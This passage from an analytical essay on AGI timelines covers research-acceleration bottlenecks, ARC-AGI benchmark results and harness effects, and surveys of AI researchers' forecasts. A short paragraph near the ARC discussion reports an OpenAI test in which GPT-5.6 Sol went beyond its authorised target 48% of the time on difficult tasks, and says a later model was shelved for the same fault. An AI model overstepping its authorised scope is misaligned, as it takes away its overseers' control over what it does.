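Amodei's statement and this estimate are compatible, because a loop can start and speed up research considerably well before it sustains itself. They conflict with Good's view, because even a machine that did all the research would not cause an explosion if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough.

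Under the model, the acceleration could also stay narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving algorithms, where a program can check each result, without getting much better at work that is hard to check. Scores on AI research benchmarks would then rise quickly while AGI remained some way off.

### What stays scarce when code is cheap

AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 10% of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments and similar work. If a company had ten times as many automated researchers but the same number of chips, the benefit would depend on how well extra thought can replace extra experiments. If research effort grows with the square root of both the number of researchers and the amount of computing power, ten times the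 researchers would give about 3.2 times the effort. If every result needs a fixed amount of both, the extra researchers would add nothing. Attempts to measure which case is closer to the truth have not produced a clear answer.

Companies can buy more chips, and better AI brings in revenue to pay for them. The total stock of AI chips has been growing by a factor of about 3.3 a year. Factories and power stations limit how much this growth can speed up, and Cunningham and colleagues expect this economic feedback loop to be slower than the one in which AI improves algorithms. The limit on experiments is the best current argument that AI research itself has a bottleneck, because it would remain even if automated researchers were as good as the best people.

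Time is a related limit. The agents in Chen and colleagues' study could make 150 attempts in two days because each took half an hour. Chen and colleagues warn that more serious failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. If each attempt took three days, five agents in parallel would need three months to make 150 attempts. More chips would let more agents work at once, but an agent that uses each result to choose its next test would still have to wait for that result.

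The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested left much of their budget unspent, so a lack of computing power did not hold them back. They lacked the judgement to choose a worthwhile test and to recognise that an approach had failed. Companies might be able to train this judgement, because the automated reviewers found many of the flaws, and a reliable reviewer could supply the score that open-ended research lacks. But the reviewers saw only two papers, both bad, so nobody knows whether they can recognise a good one. The Stanford experiment suggests that even human experts find it hard to recognise a good idea until someone has carried it out.

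## ARC-AGI and the argument that current systems lack something

Critics see several weaknesses in today's AI, including poor judgement about which experiments to run. Some argue that AGI is far off, even if deployment is fast, because current systems lack an ability that AGI requires and nobody knows how to supply it soon. They can be right that the ability is missing and necessary but still be badly wrong about how soon researchers could supply it.

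### Four candidates for the missing ability

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that neural networks learn what is typical of their training data without reliably learning the rule behind it. In the late 1990s he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, using only even numbers, which end in 0. A person who has seen 1010 copied as 1010 will copy 1111 as 1111, but Marcus's network answered 1110. This was because its last output had been trained only to produce 0, and what the other outputs had learned about copying did not carry over to it. He expects such systems to keep failing unpredictably on unusual inputs. He proposes combining them with symbolic AI, an older approach in which programs manipulate explicit symbols according to rules, as in algebra.

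Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks current systems lack a world model, an internal simulation that predicts what each possible action would do so that a system can compare plans before it acts. He would train it largely on video and other sensory data, because text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. A language model instead produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and LeCun has argued in talks that its errors must accumulate. If each token has a 0.1% chance of taking the answer permanently off course, a 5,000-token answer will be correct less than 1% of the time.

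The argument's weak point is its assumption that an error puts the answer wrong for good, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used 138,000 tokens of reasoning on one puzzle. If each token had even a 0.01% chance of introducing a permanent error, an answer of that length would have about one chance in a million of being correct, yet longer reasoning generally improves results. The paper also reprints reasoning in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 finds a possible fault in its solution and returns to check it.

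François Chollet, a software engineer and AI researcher, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Playing a game well is weak evidence of intelligence if the system needed a million practice games. He would call a system AGI if it could learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently.

Others, including the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, argue that current systems lack the ability to keep learning after training. Developers fix a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before releasing it. The model can use whatever is in the current conversation, but it doesn't get better at a job over six months as a new employee would. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who each get one attempt. When a student fails, the teacher sends them away and writes instructions for the next one.

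### What researchers told the AAAI

Many AI researchers doubt that current methods are enough to produce AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed its community for a report by 24 researchers, including Brooks (AAAI, 2025). When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to yield AGI, 76% of respondents answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

The survey had 475 respondents. About 20% were students, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and just over half were in North America. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning and 31% chose AI with a physical body, so if the AGI questions drew a similar share, the 76% is a share of about 150 to 260 people. Those who volunteered may hold stronger views than those who did not.

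The question's wording also matters, because a researcher who expected AGI within ten years, after one more good idea, could honestly have answered "very unlikely". Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* described the question as whether neural networks alone would be enough. That is a different question, because the missing idea could be a new kind of neural network. The answers on reasoning support that description better, since 61.8% of those who gave one thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic.

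The survey is good evidence that researchers expected scaling alone to fall short, but it gives no date for human-level AI. It also records opinions, whereas Chollet's ARC-AGI tests AI systems directly.

### Puzzles that nobody explains

Chollet published the first version of the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets two attempts.

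In one simple puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains wandering green lines on a black background. The second grid is the same, except that any black squares completely enclosed by green lines have turned yellow. Most people see the rule at once, without being told that enclosure matters. Every puzzle has a different rule, and the rules rely only on ideas that small children have, such as objects, counting, and inside and outside.

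ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, has the same format but combines several rules or steps in a single puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle on average, compared with 30 for the first version.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with games in March 2026, and the ARC Prize Foundation describes their design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, can press a handful of buttons or click on a square, and gets no instructions. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but the player has to discover this, along with what counts as winning. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones.

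The score depends on how few actions the player needs. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the AI takes a, its score for the level is

(h / a)²

with a cap for unusually fast solutions. Taking twice as many actions as a person therefore earns 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth only a fifteenth of the total.

The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game finished it. It dropped the games that fewer than two finished. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

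### From 3% to over 90%, and then again

| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | Competition winner, a search program | About 20% |
| 2024 | 1 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| May 2025 | 2 | Best AI model | About 3% |
| Late 2025 | 2 | Google's Gemini 3 Pro | 31% |
| July 2026 | 2 | Best AI model | Over 90% |
| March 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | 3 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
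| July 2026 | 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | 3 | GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's context management | 99.9% |

The first version of ARC-AGI withstood AI for about five years, the second for 16 months and the third for six months. The competition entries had to run on very little computing power, so they are not directly comparable with the commercial models.

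A score of 0.5% on the third version is close to complete failure. A model would score about that much if it completed the first level as efficiently as a person in four of the set's 55 games, and completed no other levels. The first level of each game is a tutorial that random button-pressing occasionally gets through.

### One model, two scores

GPT-6 Astra has two scores because ARC Prize ran it in two harnesses. A harness is the software that passes information to a model, carries out its actions and determines how much of its earlier work stays available to it. That access matters a great deal in a game of hundreds of moves.

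ARC Prize at first allowed only a minimal harness on its official leaderboard, because high scores achieved with custom harnesses partly measure the skill of whoever wrote the harness. Outside researchers had written harnesses for a few of the public games, and these gave erratic results on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

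In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the minimal harness badly hampered its models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI uses both settings in ChatGPT, and neither contains hints about the games.

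ARC Prize now reports results from both kinds of harness. Its Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write, while its Provider Adapter uses the memory features that the model's maker designed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives these scores for different amounts of reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
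| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the bottom row, the adapter raised the score from 35% to 97% even with reasoning switched off, which is surprising because there should be little private reasoning to preserve. Better handling of the game's history probably explains much of that gain.

Many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which is misleading because only Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. TNW admits in *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still eight times Sol's score.

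The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. But the 99.9% figure seems more relevant to whether AI lacks an ability that people have, since the human testers did not forget their reasoning after each move. ARC Prize replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with notes it chooses for itself.

The gap between the two harnesses is also relevant to learning after training. Astra's score at maximum effort fell by more than a third when it could keep only its own notes. This resembles Patel's saxophone lesson, with a new student at every move. ARC Prize did not design the comparison to test his argument, but the result suggests that written notes are still a poor substitute for memory.

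Other harnesses may do as well as OpenAI's. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5, which has 30.16% on the official leaderboard. But outsiders can normally run only the 25 public games, and ARC Prize has released a program that gets 100% on those by replaying human moves. If the claim is also true of the private games, Astra was not the first model able to solve them.

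### Did AI acquire the missing ability?

The simplest reading of Astra's results is that it gained the ability earlier systems were said to lack. It had to discover the rules and goals of private games, and with the adapter it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used about half as many actions per level as the baseline. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after AI learned to finish the games, and acknowledges that it was wrong.

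In a separate run, ARC Prize gave Astra a place to write and run code. For the maze with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened on screen. Astra was therefore using a world model to plan, though the world it modelled was very small.

The opposite reading is that the benchmark measures something much narrower than general learning. Chollet and colleagues describe a network that scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. It can only solve puzzles of this kind. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to solve with a specialised trick, but ARC Prize acknowledges that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life.

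Training on similar material may also have helped. In ARC Prize's tests, Gemini 3 received puzzles as grids of numbers, with no mention of ARC or colours, yet in its reasoning it called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses. It had evidently seen a lot of ARC material. A company could go further and have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks, and *ARC-AGI-3* warns that the model might then not need to adapt to a new one. Astra's 96.7% without reasoning is consistent with help from training on similar tasks, but doesn't confirm it, because Astra could still work things out in its visible notes. Outsiders can't easily tell what went into its training.

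Efficiency also depends on whether one counts moves or money. Astra needed fewer moves than people, but its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games. That is about 27 times what ARC Prize paid its human testers, who received about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses.

A third reading is that AI lacked something until a new method supplied it. Between 2019 and 2024, developers made language models vastly larger but made little progress on ARC-AGI-1. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models without extended reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, brought the breakthrough. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the methods, describes the best systems of 2025 as repeatedly proposing, checking and improving a solution.

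This third reading fits the history of version 1 best. It partly vindicates the sceptics, since those who said that larger models alone would not be enough were right. But the new method arrived quickly and did not replace language models. Researchers had published the basic technique, prompting a model to reason step by step, in 2022, two years before its effect on ARC became clear. For version 3, the first reading is largely right if limited to small, closed worlds. It is still unclear whether the ability extends to a messy job lasting months.

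### Have the sceptics changed their minds?

In September 2026 LeCun told the French magazine Alliancy that language models were "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He can fairly reply to the ARC results that a tidy grid is nothing like the physical world, where a system has to cope with noise and incomplete information. But it has become hard to argue that systems built on language models cannot plan or predict the effects of their actions.

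The same month, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported that Marcus disputed that Astra was AGI. He had already argued in 2025 that models that write and run code show he was right to call for combining neural networks with symbols. The planning programs Astra wrote itself lend his argument some support, though ARC Prize did not give Astra a code tool for the 99.9% run.

His complaint about reliability has held up better than his doubts about abstraction. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Weeks later OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of the same kind of fault. By December the latest model was GPT-6.2 Astra. In *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz found it more intelligent but less useful in many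 ways. Its predecessor had already scored 99.9% on one benchmark, so that benchmark could not show either change.

Chollet has changed his view the most. In January 2026 he and his colleagues wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation "remain firmly within the realm of science fiction". In September ARC Prize, in a post that Chollet reviewed, called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models could do. ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI, and had said when it launched version 3 of its benchmark that a perfect score would not prove a system was AGI.

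But Chollet's own criterion, which he gave in December 2024, is that AGI will have arrived when people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary humans and hard for AI. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI that improves itself, which ordinary people could not pass in a 90-minute session. If the remaining difficulty lies in tests like these, his criterion is close to being met for short tasks on a screen, though not for physical work or for learning a job over several months.

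## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

Benchmarks don't show when human-level AI will arrive, so people who want a date often ask researchers to guess. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British pioneer of AI, asked 67 researchers when computers would show the intelligence of an adult human. Hardly any expected it within ten years, and the rest divided fairly evenly between 20 years, 50 years (the early 2020s) and longer. Those who chose 20 years expected it by the early 1990s and were wrong.

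In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled several groups of researchers about when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this happening by some time between 2040 and 2050.

By January 2015, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, knew of twelve surveys on the timing of human-level AI. The surveys did not all define human-level AI the same way, so a later date in one might reflect a more demanding definition rather than more sceptical respondents. AI Impacts has since asked researchers almost identical questions four times, which makes changes of opinion much easier to see.

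### Four rounds, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts asks about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) covers every task, and full automation of labour (FAOL) covers every occupation. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the HLMI question and 774 others answered the FAOL question.

The results of the first round appeared in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the next two rounds, and a preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) discusses some of the 2023 results at greater length. AI Impacts collected answers for the fourth round in December 2024 but did not publish them until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reports the main figures.

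| Round | Respondents | Response rate | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | About 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in the 2022 round. Grace and colleagues later cleaned the data and corrected the code, which moved the result by a year.)

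In 2016 the researchers thought HLMI was 45 years away, and at the end of 2024 they thought it was 18 years away. Eight years passed between those surveys, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier. Thirteen years of that shift came between the summer of 2022 and the autumn of 2023, the period in which ChatGPT was released. AI Impacts also expanded its mailing list in 2023, from two conferences to six conferences and journals, but respondents from the added venues held similar opinions, so the expansion does not explain the shift.

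The predicted date moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022, although GPT-3 and the paper behind LLMs both came out in that period. The average researcher, like Brooks, seems to have changed his mind only after seeing a product that anyone could try, so the surveys are more useful as a record of what researchers have noticed than as a forecast.

### From three answers to one date

AI Impacts collects three pairs of a year and a probability from each respondent. Half the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the milestone to have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having arrived. The other half estimate the chance that it will have arrived after three fixed numbers of years. For HLMI, these are 10, 20 and 40 years, according to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

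Grace and colleagues then fit a curve to each person's three pairs. They use the gamma distribution, a family of curves that here start at 0% today and climb towards 100%. Two numbers define each curve, one for shape and one for scale, so it usually can't match all three pairs exactly. It also can't represent the view that the milestone may never arrive, because every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%.

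Finally, they average the curves. For N respondents, the group's probability that the milestone has arrived after t years is

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N

and the published date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

The simplest gamma curve is F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m), where m is the number of years until the probability reaches 50%. Suppose three respondents have curves of this form, with m equal to 10, 25 and 200.

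| Respondent | 10% chance after | 50% chance after | 90% chance after | Chance within 28 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 years | 10 years | 33 years | 86% |
| Ben | 4 years | 25 years | 83 years | 54% |
| Chloe | 30 years | 200 years | 664 years | 9% |
| Average of the curves | 3 years | 28 years | 347 years | 50% |

The average of the three 50% dates is 78 years, which mostly reflects Chloe's answer. Averaging the curves instead gives a 50% date of 28 years, because Chloe can't put less than 0% on the next few decades, however sceptical she is. She still has a large effect on the late dates. After a century Ana's and Ben's curves are close to 100%, so almost all of the remaining rise comes from hers, and the averaged curve doesn't reach 90% for 347 years.

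Instead of averaging the probabilities for each year, one could take their median. In the example, the median follows Ben's curve and gives 25 years, close to the result from averaging. If Ben had said 100 years, the median would give 100 years and the average 59. The two methods therefore differ most when the middle forecast is far from one of the extremes.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and compared these methods. He stresses that fitting the curves and combining them both require judgement. His code is open source, so others can try different choices.

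### Asking for a year or for a probability

The way AI Impacts phrases the question has a large effect on the forecast. In the 2023 survey, respondents who had to name years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI at 2040, while those who had to name probabilities for fixed years put it at 2057. Grace and colleagues gave the two groups equal weight and got 2047. They do not know which form of the question produces more accurate answers.

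AI Impacts assigned people to the two forms at random, so the groups should have held much the same views. The 17-year difference between them is larger than the 13-year fall between 2022 and 2023. That fall was still real, since even the group with the later forecast gave 34 years, compared with the combined 37 years of the previous round. The surveys are much better evidence that opinion has changed than of when human-level AI will arrive.

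A respondent with only a vague opinion could easily produce a difference of this size. Someone who thinks human-level AI is perhaps a couple of decades off may say 20 years when asked how long it will take to have a 50% chance of arriving. Asked for the chance within 20 years, the same person may feel that 50% is too bold and say 30%. Neither answer is unreasonable, but the simple curve through the second does not reach 50% until 39 years from now.

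Grace and colleagues also made an indirect estimate. They asked researchers what fraction of the way to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they started working in it, then projected the same speed forward. The median projection for an area was 19 years, fairly close to the direct answer of 24 years for HLMI. But this projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder than the work already done, which many sceptics deny.

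### Why do jobs come half a century after tasks?

In the fourth round, researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2042 and FAOL a 50% chance by 2098. AI Impacts did not ask when jobs would disappear, so this 56-year gap is not a forecast that employers will take two generations to use machines that can already do everything. Some readers take it that way. Vive USA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, for example, reported the earlier gap of 69 years and explained that machines able to outperform people at every task would not necessarily make all jobs disappear at once. That is true, and slow deployment would suit Brooks's argument well.

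High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better ...". Full automation of labor (FAOL) requires only that, for every occupation, "machines could be built to carry out the task better and more cheaply". Both questions include instructions to "Think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore work for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury.

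With that wording, the answers make little sense together. A job consists of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, people could build machines to do every job. FAOL should therefore come at about the same time as HLMI, or even earlier. Software that only read scans could not replace a radiologist because the job included other work, but HLMI can do that work too, by definition. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual necessarily gave contradictory answers. But AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so a difference of opinion between the groups can't explain the gap.

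Grace and colleagues call the result surprising and say they do not know its cause. They offer several possible explanations:

- Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption".
- Before the FAOL question, people had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to go.
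- Some people may have pictured physical work when they thought about jobs, but not when they thought about tasks.
- Some may have answered about adoption despite the instruction.

Disruption is unlikely to explain much of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts. The published 2023 results fit the simple curve closely, with m equal to 24 years for HLMI and 93 for FAOL. On that curve, HLMI has a 93% chance of arriving within 93 years. To bring that chance down to 50%, respondents would need to think there was a 46% chance that some disaster would permanently stop AI research.

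The order of the questions seems a better explanation. People can easily say that machines will do "every task" without thinking of any particular one. Someone who has just imagined a surgeon at work and then searched for the hardest job to automate will probably be more cautious. The most popular choice for that job was in computing and mathematics, with 91 answers, ahead of science with 77 and healthcare with 56. This is odd given how quickly AI has taken over programming, and it suggests that people find it hardest to imagine a machine doing the work they know best. AI Impacts could test whether the question order matters by asking some respondents about all occupations without the preliminary questions.

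Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, asked whether researchers really expected people to have AI that does everything better and "effectively sit on that for several generations". He was right to find this implausible, but nobody in the survey had to predict it. If some respondents answered about adoption, part of the gap reflects an expectation of slow deployment, but the survey doesn't show how large that part is.

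The gap is therefore not good evidence for the implementation bottleneck. It does mean that researchers gave two very different dates for much the same event, and newspapers nearly always choose the earlier one. Adamczewski notes that reports mention HLMI far more often than FAOL, and he combines the answers to both questions. A rough calculation with the simple curve shows what difference this makes to the 2023 results. If the two questions have equal weight, the chance reaches 50% in about 2067. If every respondent has equal weight, it does so in about 2057, because more than twice as many people answered about HLMI. (These are not Adamczewski's own figures.)

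### What would happen after human-level AI?

Other questions in the survey are more informative about a delay between human-level AI and its effects. Grace and colleagues asked how likely it was that global technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and within thirty. The median answers were 20% and 80%. On the simple curve, the first answer implies a 50% chance after about 6 years and the second after about 13, so the typical respondent expects a delay of roughly a decade. Scott Alexander's middle estimate for a different delay, the spread of AI through office work, was also ten years.

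This is much shorter than the 56 years between HLMI and FAOL, but much longer than the sudden transformation that some enthusiasts expect. AI researchers are not experts on how firms and governments change, so the estimate deserves less weight than their opinions about AI itself. They were, however, asked specifically about what happens once the machines exist.

Respondents were also divided about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. Grace and colleagues described an argument that such a loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In both 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave about even odds that the argument was broadly correct. Yet the median estimate of the chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions was only 10% within two years of HLMI and 60% within thirty years.

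In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents to imagine that one ingredient of AI progress had grown only half as much over the previous decade. On average, respondents thought progress would have slowed most if the cost of computing had fallen less, and least if researchers had put in less effort or algorithms had improved less. This supports the view that ideas lead to little progress without the means to try them. However, the differences were modest, and so many respondents answered exactly 0% or 100% that Grace and colleagues suspect some misunderstood the question.

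### The people who did not reply

For the fourth round, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It kept 1,580 of the replies after removing people it had invited by mistake. The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers who do not worry about AI may not have opened the survey, and would have answered it differently.

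Grace replies to such objections in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation described the subject only as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention danger. AI Impacts offered about $50 and sent reminders, so that people without strong opinions would also take part. Of those who answered at least one question in 2023, 95% reached the end. Grace also cites Hamilton's analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for mailing lists of more than 20,000 was about 10%.

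These are good precautions, though most of Grace's checks concern the risk of human extinction rather than dates. A vague invitation about AI progress could still attract people who are excited by it, and they may expect human-level AI sooner than their colleagues do. But one measured bias would make the survey's forecasts later, because people who took their first degree in Asia replied at only 84% of the usual rate and expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did.

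Selective replies could make the average forecast too early. Suppose two-thirds of researchers have a 50% date 20 years away, one-third have one 100 years away, and the more sceptical group is half as likely to reply. Averaging the simple curves of all the researchers would give a 50% date 31 years away, while averaging only those of the people who replied would give 25 years. That six-year error is only about a third of the difference that came from asking for years instead of probabilities.

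### Missing laboratories and old answers

AI Impacts finds its respondents through published papers, and the leading AI companies have been publishing less. According to Portfolio, the researchers who ran the fourth round think the survey probably under-represents staff of those companies, who may expect human-level AI sooner.

Adding the missing people would not change the average much if they are few. Suppose they make up a tenth of the field and have a 50% date five years away, while everyone else's is 18 years away. Including them would lower the group's average from 18 years to about 17. It matters more whether they know something the others don't. They work with models before release, which is an advantage. But people who expect AGI soon are also more likely to join a company trying to build it, and once there they have a financial interest in its success.

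The age of the answers is a more serious problem. The researchers replied in December 2024, 21 months before AI Impacts published the results, and before anyone had run a model on the second or third version of ARC-AGI. In the roughly fourteen months before they replied, the forecast date for HLMI had moved five years earlier. It would be unsafe to assume that forecasts kept changing at that rate, but there is no reason to think they stayed the same during those 21 months.

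A small poll gives some indication of how far opinion may have moved. Cybernews, an online publication, questioned 103 researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks. Of the researchers, 22% said that AGI already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% expected it in three to five years. About two-thirds therefore thought that AGI already existed or would by late 2031.

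This result can't be treated as a fifth date in the AI Impacts series, because its definition leaves out physical work and does not require machines to be better than people at everything, which makes it far easier to meet. A hundred volunteers are also a weak sample.

In the same poll, 52% of respondents said that AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Since 66% thought AGI was here or no more than five years away, at least 18% must have held both views. These people think that current methods lack something and that researchers will find it soon, so the doubts about scaling in the AAAI survey don't necessarily imply a long delay.

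### Are AI researchers good at forecasting AI?

Grace writes in the *FAQ* that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, and that opinions differ so widely that most individuals must be far from the truth. Researchers can know how to train a neural network without knowing how fast the field will move, and few have had predictions with specific dates scored, as Brooks has. Groups of trained forecasters have had their predictions scored, though mostly on questions that resolve within a few years.

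The median respondent in 2023 had also worked in their main area for only five years. Sixty per cent thought progress there had been faster in the second half of their time than in the first, and only 17% thought it had been slower. For people who started around 2018, this comparison covers a single boom and is little evidence of whether it will last. Respondents were not very aware of how much they disagreed. When asked how far their view of HLMI's timing differed from that of a typical AI researcher, 44% said "not much".

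The researchers' forecasts for different tasks are not very consistent with each other. In 2023 they gave AI a 50% chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. Yet they gave machines the same chance of doing every task better than people within 24 years. That should include solving such problems, since a person has already solved one of the Millennium problems.

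Such forecasts can at least be compared with events. Two of the clearest cases in which progress outran the forecast come from the 2016 and 2023 surveys. In 2016, the researchers expected AI to be able to write a good high-school essay by about 2026, but ChatGPT could do it by the end of 2022. In 2023, they expected that by 2028 at the latest, an AI would have a 50% chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own. By 2026, the Claude agents in the study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner had done something very similar, spending 48 hours retraining small models.

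Researchers do not always underestimate AI, though enthusiasts sometimes argue from such cases that they do. The 2016 respondents expected machines to be able to do a truck driver's job by about 2027. By 2023 the expected date for truck drivers had moved later, as had the dates for surgeons and retail salespeople. Grace and colleagues compared the 2016 forecasts for 18 tasks with those from 2022 and 2023, and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15 tasks and earlier for three. The form of the question may explain part of this, because respondents had to say how many years remained even for tasks that AI could arguably do already.

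The tasks that AI could do earlier than forecast involve writing and programming, while at least some of the late ones involve vehicles or manual work. The same division appears in Brooks's scorecard, and it makes a single date such as 2042 hard to interpret. HLMI includes both wiring a house, which the 2023 respondents expected to be possible in about 2040, and machine learning research, which they expected in 2042. If the researchers have been too cautious about computer work and too optimistic about manual work, 2042 could be too early for HLMI and far too late for a purely cognitive AGI.

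## Forecasting panels, prediction platforms and named forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, asks a panel of experts for dated forecasts that it can later score. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) describe the panel in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The institute sends the panel new questions about once a month, and the answers to some are known within a year.

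In its first rounds, the panel included 119 people who work on AI policy and 68 economists, as well as computer scientists and people from AI companies. It also had 60 superforecasters, who earned that name by forecasting accurately in earlier tournaments, mostly on geopolitics. About 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions.

### An 80% chance, and then 2050

The institute asked about AGI between 20 April and 11 May 2026 and published the answers in June, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its definition requires a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

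- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks.
- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is demanding, since a system that beat nearly every lawyer and programmer but only 80% of architects would fail it. (A footnote in the same post instead compares the system with "the top human performance", which would be harder still.) But the standard leaves out physical work, so meeting it doesn't require good robot hands.

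The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI will exist before 2100. Asked to assume that it will, experts gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

The experts' 50% date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, though people often quote it without that condition. The overall chance of AGI by any year is the conditional chance multiplied by 0.8, the chance that AGI arrives this century.

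| By the end of | Chance, if AGI comes before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so the experts' unconditional median is about 2057. This is approximate, because multiplying two group medians does not give exactly the same result as multiplying each expert's own pair of answers and then taking the median.

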